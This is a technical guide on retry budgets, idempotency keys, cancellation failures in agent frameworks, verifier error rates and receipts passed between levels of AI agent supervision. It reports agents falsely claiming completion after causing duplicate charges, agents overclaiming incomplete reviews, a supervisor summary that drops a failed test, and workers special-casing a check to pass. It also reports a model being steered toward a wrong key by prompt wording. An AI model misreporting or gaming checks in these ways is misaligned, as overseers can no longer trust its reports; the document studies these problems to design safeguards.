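When an action had finished and only the reply was lost, strong models nearly always checked before retrying and found the finished action. Weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of these episodes. Checking first couldn't reveal a request that was still running, so a better model helped much less in those cases.

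When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates involved a first attempt without a key or a retry with a changed one. A supervisor can't rely on workers to report duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate.

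The service must also honour the keys. In one experiment from *UndoBench* (2026), the servers recognised repeated requests throughout, and none of 960 runs produced a duplicate. Agents recovered in 97.2% of the scored cases, compared with 33.2% under the standard setup, where server support was incomplete. In four of the failures, the retry worked but the model later produced empty or unreadable tool calls, which a key can't prevent.

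An agent can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models a timed-out action, an empty lookup, the original key and an explicit explanation of how keys work. The four actions came from software development, such as publishing a release. Some prompts also displayed a second, invalid key, and the researchers varied only the line that described it. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each version:

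| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

With three more phrasings of each type, Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the invalid key was called a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it was described neutrally. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the original key every time. Luna left almost half of the tasks unresolved with the "unrelated" description, but counting only duplicates would make that description look as good as the "alternative" one.

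In a second study, Liu and colleagues offered no key and only weak evidence about the first attempt, so no retry met their standard. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 still chose to retry in 648 of 768 decisions. The researchers don't treat these retries as errors, because the prompts didn't explain that the lookup could be out of date. Placing "retry" first in the list of options lowered the retry rate by 17 to 27 percentage points, mainly on two of the tasks.

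These narrow tests used four artificial tasks, with one decision per case and the models' reasoning switched off. They show that small changes in presentation can alter a decision about retrying, but they don't measure how often this causes duplicates in practice. They are still a good reason to have the surrounding program attach the key instead of asking the worker to choose one. In Li's simulation, agents with such a program and services that accepted keys everywhere completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate.

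Mansoor and colleagues tested the effect of a lookup before each retry. After an ambiguous error, their wrapper, a program between the agent and its tools, checks whether the intended change exists. It allows one retry if the change is missing, and waits and checks again if the state is unclear. The check has to cover every required field, because an invoice record can exist and still lack its amount.

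In one of their two tasks, an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite had to record an invoice in a simulated system. Each figure for duplicates comes from 25 runs:

| Fault level | Chance of a timeout | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 35% | 76% | 20% |

The final invoice record was correct in at least 96% of runs with either method, so a supervisor that checked only that record would have missed most of the duplicates. In the other task, which included sending a welcome message to a new customer, the wrapper raised success at the high fault level from 64% to 100%. Across both tasks and all fault levels, four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant at the 5% level.

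The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, since the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from checking rather than retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for retrying without checking. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can fail when its lookup returns outdated information, which may explain some of the remaining duplicates.

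### Timeouts and cancellations that don't stop the work

A supervisor can cancel the slow worker and give the invoice to another, but this prevents a duplicate only if cancelling actually stops the action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether it does in six frameworks for building agents. Each test uses a small program, with no language model, to start a tool that logs the moment its action takes effect. Khan compares that moment with the reported timeout or cancellation.

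| Framework | After a timeout | After a cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action still took effect | Action still took effect if the tool ran on a separate thread |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still took effect | Same as LangGraph |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No later effect | Same as LangGraph |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No later effect. It refuses to set a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt | Same as LangGraph |
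| CrewAI | Caller saw the timeout only after the action had taken effect | Same as LangGraph |
| LangGraph.js | Action still took effect | Action still took effect, even without a separate thread |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the program that called them. All six frameworks could report an action as cancelled and then let it go ahead. The different results for timeouts suggest that developers can avoid at least some of these failures.

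Khan also tested Temporal, which records the steps of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash. An action that ran past its deadline still took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Cancellation worked if the action regularly sent heartbeats, signals that let Temporal deliver the cancellation. Without heartbeats, the same action went ahead despite the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours.

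These tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that rejects actions from a cancelled run. The gate prevented the failures in Khan's tests, but it protects only actions that pass through it. Without such a gate, a supervisor should assume that a cancelled worker's request may still be running and give the second worker the original key.

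### Undoing partial work

A request can also partly succeed. Suppose a worker submits ten invoice records in one batch and the call times out after the service has stored five. Repeating the batch would duplicate those five, so the worker should look up which records exist and submit only the missing ones. If the batch has a key and the service resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, the worker can safely repeat the whole request.

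If the worker can't finish the job, the supervisor has to decide what to undo. The rounding fix is easy to undo because each attempt can start in a new copy of version 8f31c2a, and the supervisor can discard a bad copy. Actions outside the program are harder to reverse. The company can cancel a duplicate invoice with a credit note, but the customer has still received two invoices. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

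Undoing a step can also go wrong. An agent might refund the original charge instead of the duplicate, or the refund request might time out. In Li's billing service, refunds are idempotent, so a worker can repeat one safely. The supervisor should leave irreversible steps until last where the order of work allows. A worker that checks the totals before sending the invoices has much less to undo when a total is wrong.

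### How retries let wrong results through

For work with no outside effects, the number of useful attempts depends on the check. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $a$ the false-accept rate and $b$ the false-reject rate. The check can accept an attempt that is right, with probability $p(1-b)$, or one that is wrong, with probability $(1-p)a$. The chance that it accepts a single attempt is therefore

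$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If attempts are independent, the check refuses all $n$ of them with probability $(1-s)^n$. The chance that it accepts one within $n$ attempts, and the share of accepted results that are wrong, are

$$P(\text{accepted}) = 1-(1-s)^n \qquad\qquad \text{wrong share} = \frac{(1-p)a}{s}$$

For a single task, the share of accepted results that are wrong doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because an accepted result is as likely to be right on the fifth attempt as on the first. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same result and shows that a supervisor that never gives up needs $1/s$ attempts on average. But a supervisor rarely knows how hard a task is, and across tasks of varying difficulty, results accepted on later attempts are less trustworthy.

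Suppose the check accepts 10% of wrong results and refuses 5% of correct ones. Of 1,000 tasks, half are easy ($p=0.5$) and half are hard ($p=0.05$). For an easy task, $s$ is 0.525 and 9.5% of accepted results are wrong. For a hard one, $s$ is 0.1425 and 66.7% are wrong. The supervisor retries each refused task up to four times:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct results newly accepted | Wrong results newly accepted | Wrong share of all accepted so far |
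|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 261 | 73 | 21.7% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 133 | 53 | 24.1% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 71 | 41 | 26.2% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 40 | 33 | 28.2% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 25 | 27 | 29.8% |

Most easy tasks pass early, so the ones that come back for another attempt are increasingly the hard ones. One refusal lowers the chance that a task is easy from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.475}{0.5 \times 0.475 + 0.5 \times 0.8575} = 35.6\%$$

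where 0.475 and 0.8575 are the chances that the check refuses an attempt at an easy and a hard task. By the fifth attempt, more than half of the newly accepted results are wrong.

The table also shows when to stop. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the supervisor should stop after four attempts, even if further attempts cost nothing. If it does twice as much harm, the supervisor should stop after two. If it does four times as much, even the first attempt isn't worth making with this check.

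A better check helps more than extra attempts. If the false-accept rate were 1% instead of 10%, allowing five attempts per task would produce about 582 correct results and 26 wrong ones, instead of 531 and 225. The number of correct results rises because fewer tasks end early with a wrong result.

Real checks can be worse than the one in the example. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a verifier for retail tasks that accepted 54 of 137 wrong results (39%) and refused 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). A language-model judge in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) accepted 10% of wrong results and refused 21% of correct ones.

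Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real model output. They generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, accepted the first one that passed the basic tests, and then checked it with the larger set of tests. Wrong acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the problems that remained were harder. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when they set the harm high enough, the best limit was zero.

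They also found that some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the weak models' accepted programs were wrong. Iyengar found that a strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, but the two findings are consistent because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

The exact limits from 2024 don't carry over to current workers because the models are old, the problems are short, and Stroebl and colleagues assume that every correct program passes the tests. For the Code Llama models, wrong acceptances also rose much more slowly, so the best number of attempts was higher when mistakes did little harm.

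### When attempts aren't independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this assumption in its analysis of retries. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason. If the instructions don't specify where to round, a new worker given the same instructions will probably make the same guess, and five attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

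The check can also repeat its mistakes. A test that uses only one tax rate will accept the same wrong fix every time. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, all four of the judge's false accepts came from one task that it saw four times. So a supervisor measuring the check's false-accept rate should count separate tasks rather than runs. To show that the rate is probably below 5%, it needs to try the check on wrong results from about 59 different tasks and find no false accepts.

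Workers can also learn from the check's feedback. If a refusal explains that tax is wrong on invoices with two rates, the next attempt is more likely to be right, which raises $p$. The worker might instead write a special case for the one invoice in the message, which makes a wrong fix more likely to pass and raises $a$. The wrong share could rise or fall, and the supervisor can't tell which from the number of passes. Hidden tests would help to distinguish correct fixes from special cases.

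Repairs can damage correct work as well. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two probabilities. In simpler notation, let $r$ be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong result and $d$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. If the current result is right with probability $q$, then after a repair the probability is

$$q' = q(1-d) + (1-q)r$$

Another repair helps only if $q$, the probability that the current result is correct, is below $r/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of wrong results that repairs fix and $d$ is the share of correct results they spoil. If $r$ is 30% and $d$ is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A repair then raises a 60% chance of being correct to 66%, but lowers a 90% chance to 84%.

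Most refused results are probably below such a threshold. In the retail tests, only 16 of the 99 refused results were correct. But Wu and colleagues measured damage rates of up to about 94%, which would lower the threshold to 24% with $r$ still at 30%. They tested a stopping rule based on this comparison on school mathematics problems, in a setting chosen to stress the loop. The rule used 0.72 repairs on average, and the share of correct final answers was 60.6 percentage points higher than after five compulsory repairs. The gain would presumably be smaller where repairs do less damage.

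Their rule needs up to 300 labelled examples of results before and after a repair, which many supervisors won't have. Their simpler fallback keeps the existing version unless the new one does better on the check by a clear margin. Either rule is safer than always taking the latest version.

### A retry policy

A retry budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or money, allowed before the supervisor must stop or escalate. A single limit for every failure works badly, because waiting can cure an overloaded service but not a wrong password. The evidence above suggests something like this:

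| What happened | Before another attempt | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An outside action timed out | Look up the result, then reuse the original key | The key's expiry. Without a key, retry only on proof that the first request failed for good |
| A service is briefly overloaded | Wait, a little longer each time | About 10 minutes if a person is waiting, an hour or more otherwise |
| A usage limit is exhausted | Wait for the reset time that the service gives | No attempts before then |
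| The login failed or the request was malformed | Correct the login or the request | No unchanged retries |
| A sound check refused the work | Send a specific repair request | Two attempts in total if mistakes are costly, perhaps four if they are cheap |
| The same failure came back | Change the task, the method or the worker | One attempt for each change, within the overall budget |

The limits for refused work come from the example with easy and hard tasks, so a supervisor with a different check or different tasks should calculate its own.

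The rules for services mostly follow *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The harness it describes waits between about 0.5 and 32 seconds before a retry. If the wait doubled each time, seven retries would cover that range, with about a minute of waiting in total. The harness also varies each wait at random, a common way to keep workers from all returning to an overloaded service at once. If a service asks for a wait of more than about a minute, the harness treats this as a usage limit instead of a temporary fault. These are one developer's settings, and nobody has shown that they are the best ones.

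If a budget has several limits, attempts should end when the first one is reached, and the supervisor should base any stop time it reports on that limit. In one test of the same harness, a cap on the number of waiting rounds ended the attempts after about 260 seconds, while the screen still showed a ten-minute deadline.

Automatic retries in a tool or software library also have to follow the retry policy. In Li's study, retries that happened without the agent's knowledge cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. The supervisor should turn off automatic retries for any action that isn't idempotent and has no idempotency key.

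Before retrying refused work, the supervisor should change something that could plausibly have caused the failure. In the example, an attempt made with the same instructions after two refusals has only a 15.6% chance of being right, compared with 27.5% for the first attempt. Stating the rounding rule, splitting the task or using a stronger worker could raise the chance, and would make the next attempt less likely to repeat the same mistake. The budget should apply to the whole task, so that assigning a new worker doesn't reset it.

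Fixed rules can also get in a worker's way. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested customer-service agents that a program moved through set phases, with hard-coded retry limits. With four of the five models, these agents succeeded less often than agents without such a program, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the retry limits from that of the other rules. When the researchers instead made the tools enforce one rule, verifying the customer's identity before changing an account, none of 467 changes was unauthorised and success didn't fall. A supervisor could have the billing tool enforce keys in the same way, refusing any request without one, and let the worker decide how to fix the rounding.

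When the budget runs out, the supervisor should escalate the task without relaxing the definition of done. For the rounding fix, it should pass on the best version so far, the reason for each refusal and what it changed between attempts. For the unsent invoice, a person needs the key, the time of each request and the results of each lookup. Someone with access to the billing company's internal records may be able to find out within minutes what happened to the requests, which the worker could never learn from the public list.

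## Receipts and retries across several levels of supervision

When a supervisor escalates a task, the next supervisor up may also report to someone. Suppose the company wants all of its billing software to round tax once, on the invoice total. A top supervisor splits the job between two middle supervisors, each with two workers:

- **Billing:** one worker fixes the invoice program, as before, and another fixes credit notes, the documents that cancel all or part of an invoice.
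- **Accounts:** one worker updates the monthly tax report, and another updates the export to the accounting system.

A middle supervisor accepts or refuses its workers' results and then reports upward. The top supervisor has to treat that report like any worker's completion claim.

### What a middle supervisor should pass upward

The invoice fix passes all 42 tests. One of the credit-note worker's 19 tests fails because the credit note for an invoice with two tax rates comes out a cent short. The billing supervisor refuses this result, runs out of attempts and tells the top supervisor: "Invoices and credit notes now use the new rounding rule. We ran all 61 tests."

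Both sentences are more or less true, but the failed test has disappeared. This is a realistic worry, since agents in OverclaimBench rarely admitted that a review was incomplete when they had to delegate parts of it. The billing supervisor should return a receipt of its own instead:

```
task                billing-rounding, attempt 1
combined version    5d20fa4

LOWER RECEIPTS
invoice-rounding    attempt 1, c07be95, accepted
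credit-notes        attempt 2, 91be3d7, refused

OWN CHECKS ON 5d20fa4
all tests           60 passed, 1 failed
full credit note    sample invoice: 0 cents left to pay

UNRESOLVED
credit-notes        a cent short when an invoice has two tax rates
invoice-rounding    Should invoices already sent be corrected?
not recorded        database writes, installed libraries

status              partial
```

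The references let the top supervisor open the credit-note receipt and find the failing test without reading either worker's run. The billing supervisor also needs its own checks because the combined code has a new hash, so the workers' test results don't apply to it. The question about invoices already sent has moved up two levels, and supervisors should keep passing it up until it reaches someone with the authority to answer it.

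The surrounding program can copy the verdicts and unresolved items from the lower-level receipts and compute the status, so a careless summary can't cause a refused part to be recorded as a success.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, propose a similar handoff record for agents that design and test physical products. The record refers to the artifacts, requirements, actual changes, evidence and earlier decisions, and lists unresolved items. Messages between agents can point to these stored facts but can't rewrite them, and the recipient must check the facts for itself. In one example, a design agent changes the shape of a battery's cooling plate. Before a simulation agent calculates the temperature, it must confirm that its mesh, the grid of small cells used in the calculation, comes from the new shape. It also needs its own permission to run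 the simulation, because the design agent's permission to edit the shape doesn't cover that.

This part of the paper proposes a design and reports no experimental results. Wang and colleagues call it an architectural extension, and the tests they mention for it are deterministic tests of the interfaces, not trials with teams of agents.

Separate tests of recovery, which involved no handoff between agents, did show that a failed check could disappear. Three of the test cases concerned a metal bracket with a mounting hole 2.8 mm from the edge, where the rules required at least 4 mm. The test script put correct hole positions into the plan but left the bracket unchanged, and the program then approved the bracket. A supervisor should therefore clear a failed check only when a new version passes it, not when someone submits a better description of the old version.

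### Accepted parts that fail together

Suppose the credit-note worker repairs its code and the middle supervisors accept all four results. The tax-report worker's task was to make the report match the line amounts in the invoice database, and its code does that. On the sample invoice, with three lines of 1.4 cents of tax each, the invoice program now charges 4 cents. The report still rounds each line and totals 3 cents. Over 10,000 such invoices, the company would collect $400 in tax and report $300.

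Both workers met their definitions of done, but neither definition mentioned the other program. The top supervisor therefore needs a condition for the combined result, such as "the tax on the invoices equals the tax in the report". Only the top supervisor can easily test this, because neither middle supervisor has both programs. The billing supervisor can test that a full credit note cancels an invoice, because it has both of those parts.

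It is best to write these conditions before delegating the work. If the integration check fails afterwards, the top supervisor has to correct the tax-report task before asking for a repair.

Combining results can also add errors that no worker made. Joshi and colleagues describe a medical translation task in which the final answer included information about the agents' run that wasn't in the worker's output. The answer still scored 100 on the grading rubric, so the score didn't reflect the problem. A supervisor has to inspect the finished artifact before handing it over, even if it has already inspected every part.

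### Several reports with one source

Suppose three of the workers took their expected results from the same file of sample invoices, which has the wrong tax rate for one region. All three report that their tests pass, and the figures agree across the programs. This agreement shows only that the workers used the same file, although it looks like three confirmations to the top supervisor.

A simple model shows how little the extra reports add. Let $c$ be the chance that the shared file is wrong in a way that hides a fault from every worker, and let $m$ be the chance that a worker misses the fault for reasons of its own. If $k$ workers check, the chance that all of them miss it is

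$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

If $m$ is 10%, three independent checks would all miss the fault 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the workers' shared file is wrong, that rises to 2.1%, and even ten workers can't bring it below 2%. Checking the file against the official tax rates would help more than adding workers.

Wang and colleagues give the engineering equivalent, in which two simulation reports rely on the same faulty mesh. Under their rules, a shared source prevents two reports from counting as independent support only if an error in that source could affect the result in question and nobody has controlled for it. Two invoice tests that use the same font file can still be independent evidence about tax. Wang and colleagues also want the system to check the sources again after the work is done, because two runs that were supposed to use separate meshes may have read the same cached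 copy.

A supervisor can do part of this automatically if each receipt lists its input files with their hashes. Matching hashes reveal identical copies under different names, but not different files made from the same wrong table, so the receipt should also list the source of each input.

### Releasing the next task

The tax-report worker needs to know how the new invoice program stores its totals. If it starts from a draft that the billing supervisor later refuses, it may have to redo its work. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *AutoSwarm*, describe a multi-agent system that holds back dependent tasks until their inputs have been accepted. In simplified notation, task $g$ may start only if

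$$\text{ready}(g) = \bigwedge_{h \to g} \left( C_h \wedge R_h \right)$$

Here $h \to g$ means that task $g$ depends on the result of task $h$. $C_h$ means that the result and its evidence meet the requirements set for $h$, and $R_h$ means that a reviewer, normally the worker's direct supervisor, has approved it. Tasks that need no earlier results can start at once and run in parallel. AutoSwarm counts a failed or cancelled task as "done" but doesn't release the tasks that depend on it. Once the parts are accepted, the supervisor combines them and checks the whole against the requirements of its own task before submitting it for review.

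The harness built by Joshi and colleagues handles several of these steps differently:

| | AutoSwarm | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the next worker receives | The result, its evidence, remaining limitations and intended use | A summary and references to files |
| When a dependent task starts | After review has accepted its inputs | After the earlier tasks have completed successfully |
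| When review takes place | After each task, and again for the combined result | After the planned tasks have run |
| What follows a refusal | The same worker revises its result | The reviewer creates a follow-up task |
| What limits further work | Time limits on waiting, after which the supervisor can replace the work or close that branch | A set number of extra rounds |

AutoSwarm's order is safer when a mistake would spread, because in the other harness a second worker may use a wrong result before the reviewer sees it. In AutoSwarm, though, a slow reviewer holds up every task that depends on the result.

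The harness also limits extra rounds differently depending on the task. For medical questions, the reviewer gets two extra rounds by default, and the harness reserves the last turn for submitting the answer. For command-line tasks, a repair requested in the last permitted round still runs, and Joshi and colleagues describe no further review before the official checks. Reserving a final turn seems wiser, because repairs can introduce new errors. In one of their cases, a worker sent to change a single capital letter also added an unwanted line break, which it noticed and removed itself.

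**Results for AutoSwarm.** The most relevant test used Plancraft, a set of 117 puzzles in which agents craft items in a simulated Minecraft world or recognise that an item is impossible to make. All the systems below used the same model:

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.36% |
| AutoSwarm without stated outputs and acceptance conditions | 70.09% |
| AutoSwarm without supervisory review | 61.54% |
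| Four-agent team with one coordinator | 48.72% |
| Single agent | 60.68% |

Removing review cost 15 puzzles and left AutoSwarm about level with a single agent. The result for the team with a coordinator also suggests that adding a supervisor can make things worse. However, Li and colleagues ran each system only once. Removing review also removed the requests for correction, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from holding back dependent tasks and how much from repairs. On 20 longer programming tasks, AutoSwarm beat single agents with three models by 10 to 15 percentage points, or two to three tasks, averaged over two runs.

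The other harness passed 83 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (93.26%), at $2.17 per task. Joshi and colleagues also compared it with direct answers from Claude Fable 5 on 53 medical questions. The average score rose by 19.89 points, but the median change was a loss of 1.46 points, and five questions accounted for 12.83 points of the average gain. Part of the loss on typical questions comes from the benchmark's adjustment for answer length. Before that adjustment, the harness did better on 17 questions, worse on 4 and the same on 32. The cost rose from $0.29 to $2.13 per question.

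These results are weak evidence about hierarchies. Across the harness's four main benchmarks, 703 of 720 jobs had only one worker task, so handoffs between workers were rarely used. The study also didn't remove one component at a time, so we can't tell how much the planner, the workers or the reviewer each contributed to the scores.

### When a requirement changes

Suppose all four results have been accepted, and the company then decides that every credit note must show the number of the original invoice. The credit-note receipt is now stale, although nobody has changed the code. The billing supervisor's combined receipt is also stale, because it relies on the credit-note receipt. The invoice fix is unaffected.

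When a requirement is revised, AutoSwarm cancels the earlier acceptance but keeps the output for reassessment. This makes sense because the old credit-note program may need only one extra line. If a task gains a new required input, AutoSwarm also pauses it until the input arrives.

Study 3 in *Correct Is Not Governed* measures how much work such tracking can save. Agents had completed six obligations for taking on a new vendor, and then a new privacy policy changed the evidence required for one of them. MATRIX followed its recorded dependencies and repeated only the affected task. The comparison system had no such records and safely repeated everything:

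| | MATRIX | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks repeated, three runs together | 3 | 18 |
| Unaffected receipts kept per run | 5 | 0 |
| Runs that ended up to date | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Both methods brought the work up to date, so MATRIX reduced repeated work but did not improve accuracy. The difference was sixfold because the change affected one of the six tasks in the test case. If it had affected five, MATRIX would have saved only one task per run. Salas wrote the single test case himself. The researchers' setup also notified both systems of the new policy, so the study doesn't show whether MATRIX would have detected the change.

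The method also depends on complete records of dependencies. Suppose the accounting export reads the credit-note file, but nobody recorded that. The supervisor would reopen the credit notes and leave the export's receipt accepted. If the new invoice number shifts the columns, the export will send wrong amounts to the accounting system, and every receipt will still look current. Recording that everything depends on everything is the opposite mistake, which is safe but leads to a full rerun after every change.

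Wang and colleagues simulated a related problem by hiding some of the links in a dependency network, with 200 runs for each share of hidden links. When the program treated unknown links as absent, it missed 13.23% of the affected items with 10% of links hidden and 61.73% with 40% hidden. When it marked everything that might be affected as unresolved, it missed none, but with 40% hidden it left an average of about three items per run for someone to examine.

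That only works if the program knows that a link might exist. An overlooked dependency has the same effect as one treated as absent. The surrounding program can reduce this risk by recording which files each worker opened, though that won't reveal a dependency on something the worker learned from a message. If the supervisor has reason to doubt the records, a full rerun is safer, as long as the tasks are safe to repeat.

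### How retries multiply

A limit of four attempts sounds modest, but it can apply at several levels. Suppose no worker can complete the credit-note task because its instructions contradict each other. The billing supervisor tries four workers and reports failure. The top supervisor gives the billing job to a new middle supervisor, which tries four more, and does this until it has made four attempts too. The program that launched the top supervisor then restarts the whole job, also up to four times. The credit-note task alone can use

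$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ runs}$$

If each new billing supervisor also repeats the invoice fix, that adds 16 runs. Keeping the accepted invoice receipt would cut those 16 runs to one. Repeated attempts waste money and also raise the chance of accepting a wrong result. A check that accepts 10% of wrong results would almost certainly accept at least one of 64 wrong attempts if its errors were independent.

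Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how retries multiply in ordinary software, where three layers that each make four attempts can send 64 requests to an overloaded database. It recommends retrying at only one layer. It also suggests a retry budget for each server process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which the process stops retrying and lets failed requests fail.

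Erlang/OTP, a programming language and set of libraries built for systems that must keep running, has supervisors that restart crashed processes. According to *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of its official documentation, each supervisor limits how many restarts it allows within a period, by default one in five seconds. A supervisor that exceeds its limit stops its processes and then itself, and the supervisor above decides whether to restart it. The documentation warns that these limits multiply across levels, so two levels that each allow 10 restarts can restart a process 100 times. It suggests setting a lower limit at the top level.

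For agents, a simpler answer is one budget for the whole job:

| | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | All runs for one job | The top supervisor escalates to a person | One hard task can use up the budget |
| Erlang/OTP | Restarts under one supervisor within a period | The supervisor stops, and the one above decides | Slow failures may never reach the limit |
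| Google's process budget | Retries by one server process per minute | Further requests fail without a retry | It doesn't limit the total for one job |

Erlang's time limits on restarts suit AI agents poorly because agents are slow. By default, a supervisor gives up only when a worker needs two restarts within five seconds, so it would indefinitely restart a worker that fails every 20 minutes. Erlang's supervisors also react to crashes, so they would not respond to a worker that returns the wrong tax figure but ends normally.

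For the billing job, the top supervisor could allow 10 runs in total. It would reserve four of these for first attempts at the tasks, so that work on the credit notes can't use up the runs needed for the tax report, and leave six for repairs. The surrounding program should keep the count, since the two middle supervisors work at the same time and might both try to use the last run.

A middle supervisor that has used its share should mark its attempts as exhausted when it escalates the task. The top supervisor then knows that assigning the same task to a new team would probably waste more runs. It can instead resolve the contradiction in the instructions and release some of the remaining runs, or pass the question to a person.
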